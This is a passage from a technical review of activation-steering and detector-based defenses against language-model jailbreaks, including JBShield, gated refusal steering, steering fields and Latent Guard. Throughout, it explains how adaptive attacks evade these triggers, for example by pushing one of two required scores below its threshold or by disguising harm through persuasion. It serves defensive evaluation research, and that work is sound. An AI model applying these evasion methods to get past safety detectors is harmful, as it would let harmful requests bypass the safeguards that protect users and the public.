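They conclude that the gate matches detect-then-refuse but doesn't beat it. On attack success, even that is too favorable to the gate, because this comparison looked for typical refusal phrases, whereas the 5% for prefix injection came from a judge model that read the replies. The researchers had the judge rescore 50 of the gated replies, and it found no harmful ones. But 50 is too few to rule out a rate of 5%, since a sample that size would still contain no successes about one time in 13.

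The difference in over-refusal is also tiny. The trigger fired on 21% of the OR-Bench prompts, all of them false positives. Detect-then-refuse refused all of these by design, and the steered model refused 94%. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 80 prompts, which would mean the two defenses differ by one prompt.

### How far the adaptive test goes

The strongest claim for the gate comes from an adaptive attack on Falcon-Mamba. The attacker had full access to the model and the steering, and searched separately for each of 100 harmful requests for an input that would get an answer while the refusal vector was active. The probe fired on all 100 inputs, and attack success was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% for the same inputs without the gate.

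The 1.0% supports only a limited conclusion, for two reasons. The attack was weak even against the undefended model, where it got answers to only 15 requests, while a simple template had reached 98%. The search was also designed to overcome the steering, not to lower the probe's score. The probe fired every time, so these inputs didn't evade it by accident, but this doesn't show that it would withstand a deliberate attempt. A separate attack that targeted the probe was far more successful.

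The appendix reports the same kind of test on Mistral, a transformer, where the defense was much less effective. The table compares the adaptive attack with an ordinary one that used the same search against the undefended model. It shows attack success rates in percent, as scored by two automated judges.

| Attack on Mistral 7B | Judge | No defense | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Llama Guard | 41.0 | 18.0 |
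| Adaptive | Llama Guard | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary | ShieldGemma | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| Adaptive | ShieldGemma | 16.0 | 12.0 |

The adaptive attack canceled the defense completely according to Llama Guard's verdicts, but removed most of its benefit according to ShieldGemma's. Bosco and Srinivasan trust ShieldGemma here because the attack pushes the model to open its reply with agreement, and they think this opening affects Llama Guard's verdict. That is plausible, but ShieldGemma is also biased. When two people checked a sample of replies, both considered 10 harmful that ShieldGemma had labeled safe. The sample came only from Falcon-Mamba, so people haven't checked either classifier's verdicts on Mistral's replies.

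When the test was repeated with three random seeds, for 300 prompts in total, the ordinary attack succeeded against the gate 3.7% of the time and the adaptive attack 15.3%, as measured by ShieldGemma. With no defense, the ordinary attack had succeeded 17.7% of the time, so the gate gave little protection against the adaptive attack.

This damage came from the trigger. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the refusal vector on for every prompt, the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time. By the same reasoning as for Hermes 2 Pro, at least 13 of the 15.3 percentage points come from steering that should have been on and wasn't. The attacker had been working against the steering, but Bosco and Srinivasan explain that the inputs also lowered the probe scores at individual layers, so the code added the refusal vector at fewer of them.

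### When gibberish counts as a successful attack

Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba. Attack success was 100% on all three templates, which is worse than with no defense, but only 9.5% of the model's replies to harmful prompts were coherent.

Their version of CAST used their own probe as the trigger, so the result doesn't test CAST's condition vector. The difference was in the refusal vector, which they computed from the residual stream instead of from a single layer's update. When the probe fired, this vector turned the reply into repetitive text, which wasn't a refusal and which the judge scored as compliance. Replies to harmless prompts stayed coherent because the trigger never fired on them, so the vector was never applied.

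If only coherent replies can count as successes, CAST's attack success rate was at most 10.5% for prefix injection, 7% for roleplay and 11% for fiction. The roleplay and fiction rates are lower than the gate's 30% and 16.5%. The 100% figure therefore mostly measures incoherent text, though CAST is still not a good defense, because a model that produces nonsense is broken.

Weaker steering reduced CAST's score to 41% at its best setting. In a test of 40 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, weak steering along a direction from the residual stream cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% with fully coherent replies. So a vector from the residual stream can work, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

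Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found the same scoring problem in experiments that removed refusal instead of adding it. Their strongest interventions produced incoherent text that a safety judge labeled unsafe, and a human audit supported this reading. They therefore count a reply as a jailbreak only if the judge labels it unsafe and it passes an automatic check for signs of incoherence, such as unusual length, low word variety and repeated phrases. They also use a second judge to check whether the reply carried out the harmful request. In Gemma 2 2B, the two judges agreed barely more often than chance, which suggests that many of the apparent jailbreaks weren't real.

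The error is smaller when the steering strength is well chosen. In Bosco and Srinivasan's human check, both raters found only 4 of the 67 replies the judge had flagged as harmful to be incoherent. The judge's other mistakes were also mostly safe replies counted as harmful, so the gate's success rates on Falcon-Mamba are more likely too high than too low.

### What steering still offers over a fixed refusal

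Steering could handle false positives better than a fixed refusal. Detect-then-refuse rejects every harmless request that sets off the trigger, while a steered model can still answer. But the steering has to be strong enough to stop jailbreaks and weak enough to let the model answer harmless requests. On Falcon-Mamba it was too strong, and the steered model refused 94% of the false positives. Weaker steering would have let more of them through, but it failed to stop the attacks.

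A steered model also generates its own refusals, which can mention the request or suggest something safer. Users might prefer these to the same message every time. Varied refusals might also make the trigger harder to study from outside, because an attacker can see exactly when the trigger fired if the message is fixed. Bosco and Srinivasan counted refusals and harmful answers, which can't show whether either advantage is real.

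However, steering gets less reliable as replies get longer. The results above come from replies of at most 64 tokens, or a few sentences. When Bosco and Srinivasan allowed 256 tokens, attack success with the gate rose from 5% to 17.5% for prefix injection and from 30% to 55% for roleplay. Only 10.5% and 23.5% of those longer replies, respectively, were coherent, so some of the increase probably comes from gibberish. But they found no steering strength that both stopped the attacks and kept the text readable. Detect-then-refuse doesn't have this problem, because its decision depends only on the prompt and its refusal is written in advance.

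Steering has a clearer advantage when the goal isn't refusal. DSAS, for example, aims to make a model's text less toxic while the model continues with the task, which a fixed message can't do.

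## How have these defenses fared when the attacker aims at the trigger?

The adaptive attack on Bosco and Srinivasan's gate targeted the steering and lowered the probe's scores only as a side effect. JBShield, another gated defense, has faced an attack on the trigger itself. Its developers (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, *JBShield*, 2025) ran adaptive attacks on it, and none succeeded on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (*Revisiting JBShield*, 2026) then attacked the same defense on the same model. For 47 of 100 harmful requests, they found an input that got a harmful answer without setting off the trigger.

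### Two directions and two scores

Zhang and colleagues compared the activations of harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. They call the difference between harmful and harmless prompts the toxic concept. They found that jailbreaks mostly share it, so the disguise doesn't remove the signs of harm from the activations. Jailbreaks also differ from plain harmful requests, and the researchers believe this difference, which they call the jailbreak concept, turns a refusal into an answer.

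As evidence, they looked up which words in the model's vocabulary lie closest to each concept. In Mistral 7B, these included "caution" and "warning" for the toxic concept and "sure" and "yes" for the jailbreak concept. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because for one attack method "sure" was also the closest word to the toxic concept, and for another the list was mostly meaningless fragments.

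JBShield represents each concept by a direction. To get the toxic direction v_t, it pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random, subtracts one activation from the other at the last token, and takes the direction that best accounts for all the differences. The jailbreak direction v_j comes from pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. JBShield takes each direction from the layer where the activations of its two groups are least alike.

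The defense needs only 30 prompts of each kind for this calibration. However, the 30 jailbreaks all come from one attack method, so the defender builds a separate jailbreak direction for each method. In most tests on Mistral, a direction built for one method also detected others.

A new prompt then gets two scores:

s_t = cos(h − m_harmless, v_t)

s_j = cos(h − m_harmful, v_j)

Here h is the last token's activation at the layer for that direction, m_harmless and m_harmful are the average activations of the harmless and harmful calibration prompts, and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose the harmless average is (2, 1), the toxic direction is (0, 1) and the new activation is (5, 5). Its difference from the harmless average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the toxic score is 4/5, or 0.8.

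The trigger fires only if both scores are high enough:

g = 1 if s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j, and g = 0 otherwise

There is good reason to require both scores to be high. A plain harmful request has a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, and the model usually refuses it without help. A harmless request inside a jailbreak template should have a low toxic score and a high jailbreak score, and it doesn't need to be refused. To test the second case, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in 850 jailbreaks with harmless content. The trigger wrongly fired on 57 of them with Llama 3 8B and 692 with Mistral 7B.

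### Steering along the same directions

When the trigger fires, the code changes the activations at both layers:

h' = h + δ_t v_t at the layer for the toxic direction

h' = h − δ_j v_j at the layer for the jailbreak direction

JBShield steers along the two directions that its trigger measures. The change along the first, v_t, makes the later layers represent the prompt as more harmful, and the change along the second removes some of what distinguishes a jailbreak from a plain harmful request. The strength of each change is calculated from averages. For example, if harmful prompts average 6 along v_t and harmless prompts average 2, then δ_t, the strength of the first change, is 4.

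Across nine published attack methods and five models, JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to just under 3%. Either change alone reduced it only to 12% or 13%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this small loss to the trigger. They write in the abstract, overview and results that the steering runs only when the detector has identified a jailbreak. They seem to contradict this in one sentence, where they write that weakening the jailbreak concept also helps when a prompt has got past "external detection". They don't explain that phrase, which may refer to a separate filter. The three explicit statements are better evidence, so JBShield is an ordinary gated defense with one trigger for both changes.

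### The developers' own adaptive tests

Zhang and colleagues adapted three published attack methods to counteract the steering and generated 50 prompts with each method for each of the five models. On average across the models, the attacks succeeded 3.6%, 4.0% and 0.4% of the time. (The paper's text also gives 0.4% for the first method, but the figures in its table average 3.6%.) The highest success rates were 18% on Vicuna 7B and 14% on Mistral 7B. None of the attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

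A comparison within the same paper suggests that the adaptive attacks behind these apparently strong results were weak. With JBShield on, the ordinary version of the second method succeeded on 36% of requests on Mistral, and the adaptive version on 14%. On Vicuna 7B, the figures were 18% and 0%. Someone who knows about a defense can still use the ordinary attack, so extra knowledge should never lower the best achievable success rate. When an adaptive attack does worse than the ordinary one, its search for inputs has probably gone wrong.

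Adaptive attacks also sometimes did worse than ordinary ones when Google tested defenses for its Gemini models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the adaptive attack matched or beat the ordinary one in 16 of 24 comparisons and did worse in the other eight.

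It is also unclear what the JBShield test measured. The text describes attacks on the steering, but the caption of the results table names the detector, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the trigger fired.

### The re-evaluation

Derya and Sunar tested a much stronger attacker, one who knew everything about the model and JBShield, including JBShield's directions and thresholds. The attacker couldn't change the model or JBShield and could only add text to the end of a request. An input counted as a success if the trigger didn't fire and an automated judge considered the reply unsafe. The 100 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

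They tried the attack with three aims. Their percentages are shares of the inputs the search produced, but the search sometimes produced none, so the last column converts them to shares of all 100 requests.

| What the attacker aimed at | Requests with an input | Success among those (%) | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal only | 98 | 6.1 | 6 |
| The trigger only, best version | 94 | 50.0 | 47 |
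| Both | 88 | 53.4 | 47 |

Attacking the refusal alone failed because the trigger caught nearly all of the inputs. The combined attack succeeded on no more of the 100 requests than the attack on the trigger alone, because its search found inputs for fewer requests. Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the strongest, which is true if only the inputs found are counted.

Chance can't explain the gap between these results and the developers' zero. If the true success rate were even 10%, an attack would fail on all 50 prompts only about once in 200 tests. The choice of requests doesn't explain it either, because the combined attack also succeeded on 46 of 100 requests from JBShield's own test set. The ordinary version of the attack didn't get past JBShield in Derya and Sunar's tests, which suggests that they had set the defense up properly. They most likely ran a better attack than the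 developers did. They couldn't repeat the developers' version, because the developers' paper doesn't describe it in detail and they found no public code for it.

They had a reason to look for weaknesses, because they propose a replacement detector called RTV. An automated judge alone decided which replies were harmful, and a human check might change the count somewhat. But neither point could plausibly account for all 47 successes.

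*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also re-tests published defenses with attacks designed for them, and it treats its results as coming from a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers. The same applies to JBShield. It may well stop the nine published attack methods as often as Zhang and colleagues report, but those results don't show how well it would stop an attacker who studies it first.

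### Did the steering help after the trigger had failed?

Derya and Sunar also tested the same 88 inputs with JBShield's steering, and attack success fell from 53.4% to 30.7% of those inputs, or from 47 to 27 of the 100 requests. The steering seems to have stopped 20 attacks that the trigger had missed.

The trigger fired on none of the 88 inputs, so in the defense that Zhang and colleagues describe, the steering should never have run and both figures should have been 47. All 47 successes belong to the "missed and answered" part of the attack success rate, which steering can't reduce.

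The explanation is probably in how Derya and Sunar set up the steering, which they describe in two ways. In their results, they write that it applies to prompts detected as jailbreaks, as in the original paper. But in their background section, each score independently controls its own change to the activations. Only the second description fits the numbers. One score was above its threshold on all 88 inputs, so one of the two changes would have run every time. The developers had already found that either change still works fairly well without the other.

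The 27 is therefore the result for a variant of JBShield, and 47 is the better estimate for the original design. The variant did better against this attack, but it would also steer harmless prompts more often, because a single high score triggers it. Derya and Sunar don't report over-refusal for the variant.

### Why requiring both scores fails

A rule that requires two high scores fails when either one is low. In the re-evaluation, one score correctly exceeded its threshold on all 88 inputs, but the rule never triggered because the other score stayed below its threshold on all of them.

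The weakness arises because the combined rule misses a jailbreak whenever either score misses it. Suppose that each score alone misses 10% of ordinary jailbreaks. The combined rule then misses between 10%, if both scores miss the same prompts, and 20%, if they miss different ones. These rates are tolerable, and in return the rule has fewer false positives than either score alone. But if an attacker can make one score miss every jailbreak, the combined rule also misses them all, however good the other score is.

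An obvious repair is to fire when either score is high, which would have caught all 88 inputs. But the attacker only had to lower one score and had no reason to work on the other, so this isn't evidence that the rule would hold against an attacker who targeted both. The rule would also fire on many harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, the developers classified 793 of their 850 harmless requests in jailbreak templates as having only the jailbreak concept, and the new rule would fire on all of those. A defender might accept this because few ordinary users send such prompts, but the rule would also have the false positives of both scores on everyday requests.

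### Recalibration

JBShield's directions and thresholds depend on its calibration prompts, so the failure might have been specific to one set of them. To test this, Derya and Sunar rebuilt the defense with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind and ran a new attack on each version.

| Calibration prompts of each kind | Requests with an input | Success against the detector (%) | Per 100 requests, detector | Per 100 requests, steering |
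|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 59.0 | 52 | 29 |
| 20 | 87 | 43.6 | 38 | 23 |
| 30 | 88 | 53.4 | 47 | 27 |
| 40 | 92 | 64.1 | 59 | 35 |
| 50 | 89 | 53.9 | 48 | 29 |

More calibration data didn't consistently help the defense. The attack did best against the version calibrated on 40 prompts and worst against the version calibrated on 20. Each size was run only once, so the differences may reflect which prompts were in each set as much as how many there were.

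Derya and Sunar conclude that the weakness is structural and doesn't depend on the calibration. The table supports this conclusion for calibration sets of this size. But the attacker knew the new directions and thresholds each time, so the test doesn't show whether inputs designed for one version would still work after a recalibration hidden from the attacker.

### One model and one kind of attack

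The re-evaluation covers only Llama 3 8B. One model is enough to disprove a general claim that JBShield resists adaptive attacks, and this one was a demanding test because JBShield had stopped every attack on it in the developers' adaptive tests. The rule has the same logical weakness on Mistral and Vicuna, but how easily an attacker can lower one score and still get an answer depends on the model's activations, so the figure of 47 in 100 may not hold for those models.

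All the attacks are also of one kind, adding a string of often meaningless text to the request. A defender could look for such text directly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a simple filter for improbable text was 85% accurate against the ordinary version of this attack on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield did not have to get past such a filter. An attacker could try to evade the filter with more natural wording, but this would add another condition for the input to meet.

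Most attackers also lack full knowledge of the defense. A company that offers a model only through a website doesn't reveal its activations or thresholds. An attacker can inspect both in an openly released model, but can also run that model without the defense. The full-knowledge test is still useful because it doesn't assume that the defense stays secret, but its result of 47 in 100 doesn't predict how often ordinary users would succeed.

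### A steering field without a threshold

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defense without a threshold. They focus mainly on jailbreaks that look unlike the training data. When they trained AlphaSteer, the matrix method of Sheng and colleagues, on only one attack method for Mistral 7B, it scored 8.8 against that method but averaged 32.3 against five others, compared with 59 without a defense.

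These are StrongREJECT scores, based on a small language model's grades of how harmful and specific each reply is. They run from 0 to 100 here but aren't percentages of requests, since a score of 16 could mean that 16 replies in 100 were fully harmful or that 32 were half as harmful.

The new method uses a small neural network f that turns an activation into a single number. Training makes this number high for activations that lead to a refusal and lower for other activations. The defense then moves each activation in the direction in which f rises fastest, over several small steps:

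h_(k+1) = h_k + η∇f(h_k)

∇f is the slope of f at the current point, a vector that gives the direction of the steepest rise and how steep it is. η is the step size. If the slope is (2, 0) and η is 0.5, the activation moves by (1, 0), and the code then measures the slope again at the new point. The slope differs from point to point, so each input gets its own direction and strength, which is why the researchers call the result a steering field.

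The slope also replaces the trigger. Training pushes it toward zero around harmless activations, so steering should hardly change them, and makes it steep around jailbreaks. Training doesn't require any jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues take the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and shift them in directions that change the model's behavior, so that many now lead to a harmful answer. Training alternates between finding shifts that the current field corrects poorly and improving the field on them.

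On Mistral 7B, this reduced the average score over six attack methods from 59.7 to 5.3. AlphaSteer reached 5.9, but only after training on jailbreaks from the same methods. However, the field still has some effect on harmless prompts. The model refused 20.7% of OR-Bench questions that are harmless but close to the boundary, up from 1.7%. With AlphaSteer, it refused 25.6%.

### What happened when the attacker knew about the field

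Chen and colleagues ran two adaptive tests on Mistral 7B, using the family of attacks that Derya and Sunar used against JBShield. In the first, the attacker searched for inputs that would get a harmful answer while the steering was on. In the second, which is the closest equivalent here to aiming at a trigger, the attacker could also read the field and looked for inputs on which its steering would be weak.

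| Attack on Mistral 7B | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| No defense | 63.34 |
| Steering field, attacker unaware of it | 7.10 |
| Steering field, attacker searches with steering on | 12.55 |
| Steering field, attacker also aims for weak steering | 15.54 |

Knowing the field more than doubled the attacker's score, but the score stayed at about a quarter of the undefended level. Each gain in knowledge made the attack stronger, which was not the case in JBShield's adaptive test. This result is therefore better evidence than the zeros that JBShield's developers reported on Llama 3, even though its scores are higher.

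It doesn't show that a field is safer than a threshold, because the two defenses faced different attacks on different models, with different measures of success, and outsiders have tried to break only JBShield. A threshold has also held up in a test by its developers. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defense for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images and text. If the component of an activation along a jailbreak direction exceeds a threshold, the defense removes that component.

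The attacker in that test knew the directions, the threshold and the removal rule, and had to find an image patch that would get harmful answers without crossing the threshold. An ordinary patch succeeded on 79% of 100 examples without the defense and on 12% with it. Three versions of the patch that took the threshold into account succeeded on 14%, 6% and 12%.

The threshold appeared to hold, but the attacker had to find one patch that worked for all 100 examples. Derya and Sunar instead searched for a separate input for each request, which is easier for the attacker. One of the informed patches also did only half as well as the ordinary one, so the outcome depended heavily on how well the search went.

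A low attack success rate can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak, and developers testing their own defense have little incentive to keep improving an attack that fails. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) examined 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had first reported attack success near zero, but these results did not hold up under stronger adaptive tests.

For the steering field, Chen and colleagues report how far each search was from its goal when it ended. The distance was 0.33 against the undefended model, and 0.96 and 0.82 in the two adaptive tests. The field may have made the goal unreachable, or it may have made the search harder without removing the inputs the attacker was looking for. A longer search or a different kind of attack could help distinguish these possibilities.

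## Does sharing one direction make trigger and steering fail together?

JBShield measures and steers along the same directions, while Bosco and Srinivasan use separate directions for their probe and their refusal vector. If the trigger stays off, neither defense steers, and the only refusal left is the one the model learned in training. Separate directions don't help in that case, though they might otherwise prevent a single change to the input from disabling both parts of the defense. A coupled failure happens when one change to the input keeps the trigger from firing and also weakens the trained refusal.

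So it matters whether the trigger shares its direction with the refusal vector that the defense adds or with the refusal direction that the model's own refusals depend on. The trigger and steering can also share only the layer they work at.

### Sharing a direction with the refusal vector

If an input evades an on/off trigger, the defense never adds the refusal vector, so it doesn't matter whether the trigger and the vector share a direction.

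The choice of steering vector matters for inputs that the trigger catches. Bosco and Srinivasan chose theirs separately from the probe's direction for that reason, which is unrelated to evasion.

### Sharing a direction with the model's own refusals

An attacker who has evaded the trigger still needs an answer from the unsteered model. The model's refusal signal is the component of an activation along its refusal direction. If lowering the harm score also lowers the refusal signal, evading the trigger also helps the attacker get that answer.

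Suppose the harm score for some harmful request must fall by 3 to get below the threshold, and the refusal signal must fall by 4 before the model answers. The score and the signal are each a dot product of the same activation with a direction of length 1. What is the smallest change to the activation that lowers both by enough?

If the two directions are at right angles, the attacker has to move the activation 3 units along one and 4 along the other. By Pythagoras, the total change has length 5.

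For other angles, let c be the cosine between the directions. Put the trigger's direction on the first axis, at (1, 0). The refusal direction is then (c, √(1 − c²)). Moving the activation down by x on the first axis and by y on the second lowers the harm score by x and the refusal signal by cx + √(1 − c²) · y, so the conditions are

x ≥ 3 and cx + √(1 − c²) · y ≥ 4

The cheapest way to lower the refusal signal by 4 is to move straight against the refusal direction. This change has length 4 and lowers the harm score by 4c. If c is 0.75 or more, the harm score has fallen by at least 3 and the attacker is done. If c is smaller, the score is still too high, and the cheapest solution lowers it by exactly 3. Setting x = 3 in the second condition gives y = (4 − 3c) / √(1 − c²), and the length of the change works out as

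√((25 − 24c) / (1 − c²))

| Cosine between the directions | Smallest change that does both | Fall in harm score from lowering only the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.0 | −2 (the score rises) |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 |

Getting an answer from the undefended model already takes a change of 4. At a cosine of 0.75 or higher, the trigger doesn't increase the required change, so a jailbreak written for the undefended model also gets past the trigger, even if its author didn't know about it. At a cosine of 0, the required change is a quarter larger, and at −0.5 it is about three quarters larger. At −1, no change can both get an answer and avoid the trigger, because lowering the refusal signal raises the trigger score and vice versa. But such a trigger would be useless, because harmless prompts have a low refusal signal and would all set it off.

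The sizes of the required changes matter as much as the angle between the two directions. If the harm score had to fall by 5 instead of 3, the attacker would need a change of 5 even at a cosine of 1. A trigger that shares the refusal direction completely can therefore still make the attack harder if its threshold is low enough. Evading the trigger also doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. In the original example, a change of 3 at a cosine of 1 evades the trigger but lowers the refusal signal by only 3, so the model still refuses.

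### What the linear case leaves out

Attackers choose words, so they can't directly move an activation 4.2 units in a chosen direction. There may be no text that produces the smallest change, and any rewording also moves the activation in many other directions.

Measuring the change by its length also assumes that activations are equally easy to move in every direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the refusal direction of OLMo 3 7B, an open chat model, is among the 10% of directions in which activations vary least. Ordinary differences in wording therefore barely move the refusal signal, so a change of 4 units along the refusal direction could be harder to achieve than the same change in other directions.

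The network is also nonlinear, so later layers can turn a harmfulness signal into a refusal signal even if the two directions are at right angles where the trigger reads them. *Minionese*, summarizing Wollschläger and colleagues' work on refusal cones, states that researchers have to account for both linear and nonlinear effects before they can call two mechanisms distinct.

The cosine between two directions is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated directions in OLMo's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But at the token just before the reply, the activations effectively vary in only about 15 directions, and Reblitz-Richardson found that chance can produce cosines of up to about 0.4 there. So a cosine of 0.1 could mean a slight overlap at one token and no detectable overlap at another.

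### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The best evidence that a trigger can avoid the refusal direction comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from AdaSteer's). Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. The paper compares activations at the user's last token with those at the last template token in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

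They averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the user's last token, harmful requests that the model had answered were mostly closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the last template token, they were mostly closer to the average for answered harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activation at the user's last token mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the activation at the last template token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse.

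The template tokens also affect behavior. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

The harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. With that cosine, the formula above gives a required change of 4.8, almost as large as if the directions were at right angles. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that both numbers come from the same activation, and here they come from different tokens.

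To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left most at "No". If the refusal direction had made the model treat the requests as harmful, it should have changed the replies too.

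The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost no effect otherwise. "No" is also the correct reply as well as a typical start to a refusal, so the refusal direction may just have made that word more likely. That explanation still fits the researchers' view that the refusal direction controls how the reply begins more than how the model assesses the request.

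*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a similar separation in multi-turn conversations, with only weak cosine similarity between harmfulness directions and refusal-related directions. It calls the two "partially distinct".

Low cosines can mislead, though. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, also measured a cosine of about 0.1 and at first concluded that refusal depends on something separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew this conclusion because the model had refused many harmless test prompts over alarming words, which distorted the refusal direction. A better test varied harm and alarming wording separately and found that refusal mainly followed harm. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming and 8% of ordinary ones.

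### The separation works mostly one way

Two signals can depend on each other even if they have separate directions. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, so a stronger harmfulness signal can cause refusal. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2, where the harmfulness signal alone may not be enough to cause refusal.

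Reblitz-Richardson tested the same dependence in OLMo 3 by swapping parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs and measuring how much the model's refusals changed. Swapping a single harmfulness direction changed refusals about as much as swapping a larger set of directions related to morality, although the larger swaps changed the model's moral judgments more. Refusal seems to depend on harmfulness but not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

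Two results limit this conclusion. About three quarters of what drove refusal in OLMo lay outside the moral directions, so lowering the harmfulness signal removes only part of it. The pattern may also differ between models, since a less direct comparison suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on a broader range of moral content.

The reverse dependence is weaker, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests while its internal signs of harm remain. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began answering new harmful requests, but their harmfulness signal barely changed.

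Given this asymmetry, a trigger that measures harmfulness still fires on jailbreaks that only suppress refusal, because the harm score stays high. An input that lowers the harm score itself evades the trigger and also removes one of the causes of refusal, even if the two directions are nearly at right angles.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on the harmfulness representation. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless example requests. For a new request, it takes the activation at the user's last token in each layer and computes

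harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, m_harmful) − cos(h, m_harmless)]

where m_harmful and m_harmless are the average activations of the two sets of examples in that layer. If the score is above zero, the request is closer to the harmful examples and Latent Guard flags it. It doesn't steer, but it could serve as the trigger for gated steering or for detect-then-refuse.

The researchers tested Latent Guard on harmful requests that each model had already answered, so every request it missed got past both the model's refusal and the detector. The table gives the percentage missed.

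| Model | Nonsense suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0 | 25.0 | 46.5 | 45.4 |

Nobody designed these jailbreaks to evade Latent Guard, and it caught nearly all of those that add a nonsense suffix. This fits the idea that such suffixes suppress refusal without affecting harmfulness. Persuasion jailbreaks instead rewrite the request with an argument for why the model should help, which in some cases pushed the harm score below zero. Between a quarter and well over half of the successful persuasion jailbreaks were coupled failures.

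Zhao and colleagues don't report how often Latent Guard misses jailbreaks that the model refuses. If it missed those as often as jailbreaks the model complies with, the two failures would be independent.

They do compare Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text. Llama Guard has its own parameters, so it shares no direction with the models it protects, but it still missed every successful persuasion jailbreak on Llama 2, 93% of them on Llama 3 and 82% on Qwen2. Some disguises evidently make a request look less harmful to almost any reader, so separating the trigger from the model's internals doesn't guarantee that the trigger and the model will make independent mistakes. But it can help, since Llama Guard missed only 9% of the template jailbreaks on Qwen2, which Latent Guard often missed.

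Latent Guard also performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of harm. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the version for Qwen2 caught only 20% to 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. The likely reason is that harmfulness directions differ between categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A trigger built on one kind of harm may therefore give another kind a low score even when the request isn't disguised.

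None of these tests involved an attacker trying to lower Latent Guard's score, so they provide little evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

### How jailbreaks affect the two signals

Persuasion may not be an exception. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak on seven chat models. They computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, then measured how closely activations aligned with it at the end of the request. Successful jailbreaks clearly reduced this alignment in most models. The reduction was smallest in MPT 7B.

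This is compatible with the finding that harmfulness often survives a jailbreak, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a plain harmful request scores 5 and the threshold is 0. A jailbreak that lowers the score to 1 has greatly reduced the harmfulness signal, as Ball and colleagues found, but it still sets off the trigger, as happened in most of the tests of Latent Guard with nonsense suffixes and templates. The score is now closer to the threshold, though, so an attacker who knows about the trigger would not have to lower it as much further.

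Ball and colleagues also tested how much of a jailbreak's effect comes from lowering harmfulness. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it makes to the activations, then subtracted this average while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. On Vicuna 13B, only 2% of them still worked. When they first removed the harmfulness component from the subtracted vector, 48% still worked, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector. So most of the protection on Vicuna came from restoring harmfulness. On MPT 7B, removing that component made almost no difference.

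The researchers found no clear link between how far a type of jailbreak lowers harmfulness and how often it succeeds. On Vicuna 13B, one of the two types that lowered it most succeeded on only 33% of requests, while a type that lowered it little on Qwen 1.5 14B succeeded on about 96%. This counts against the idea that harmfulness alone determines whether the model answers. It doesn't rule out a link for individual requests, because the researchers measured harmfulness only on successful examples and compared averages for a dozen or so types.

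Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked at both signals together. On Llama 3.1 8B they compared successful jailbreaks of three kinds and found a different pattern for each:

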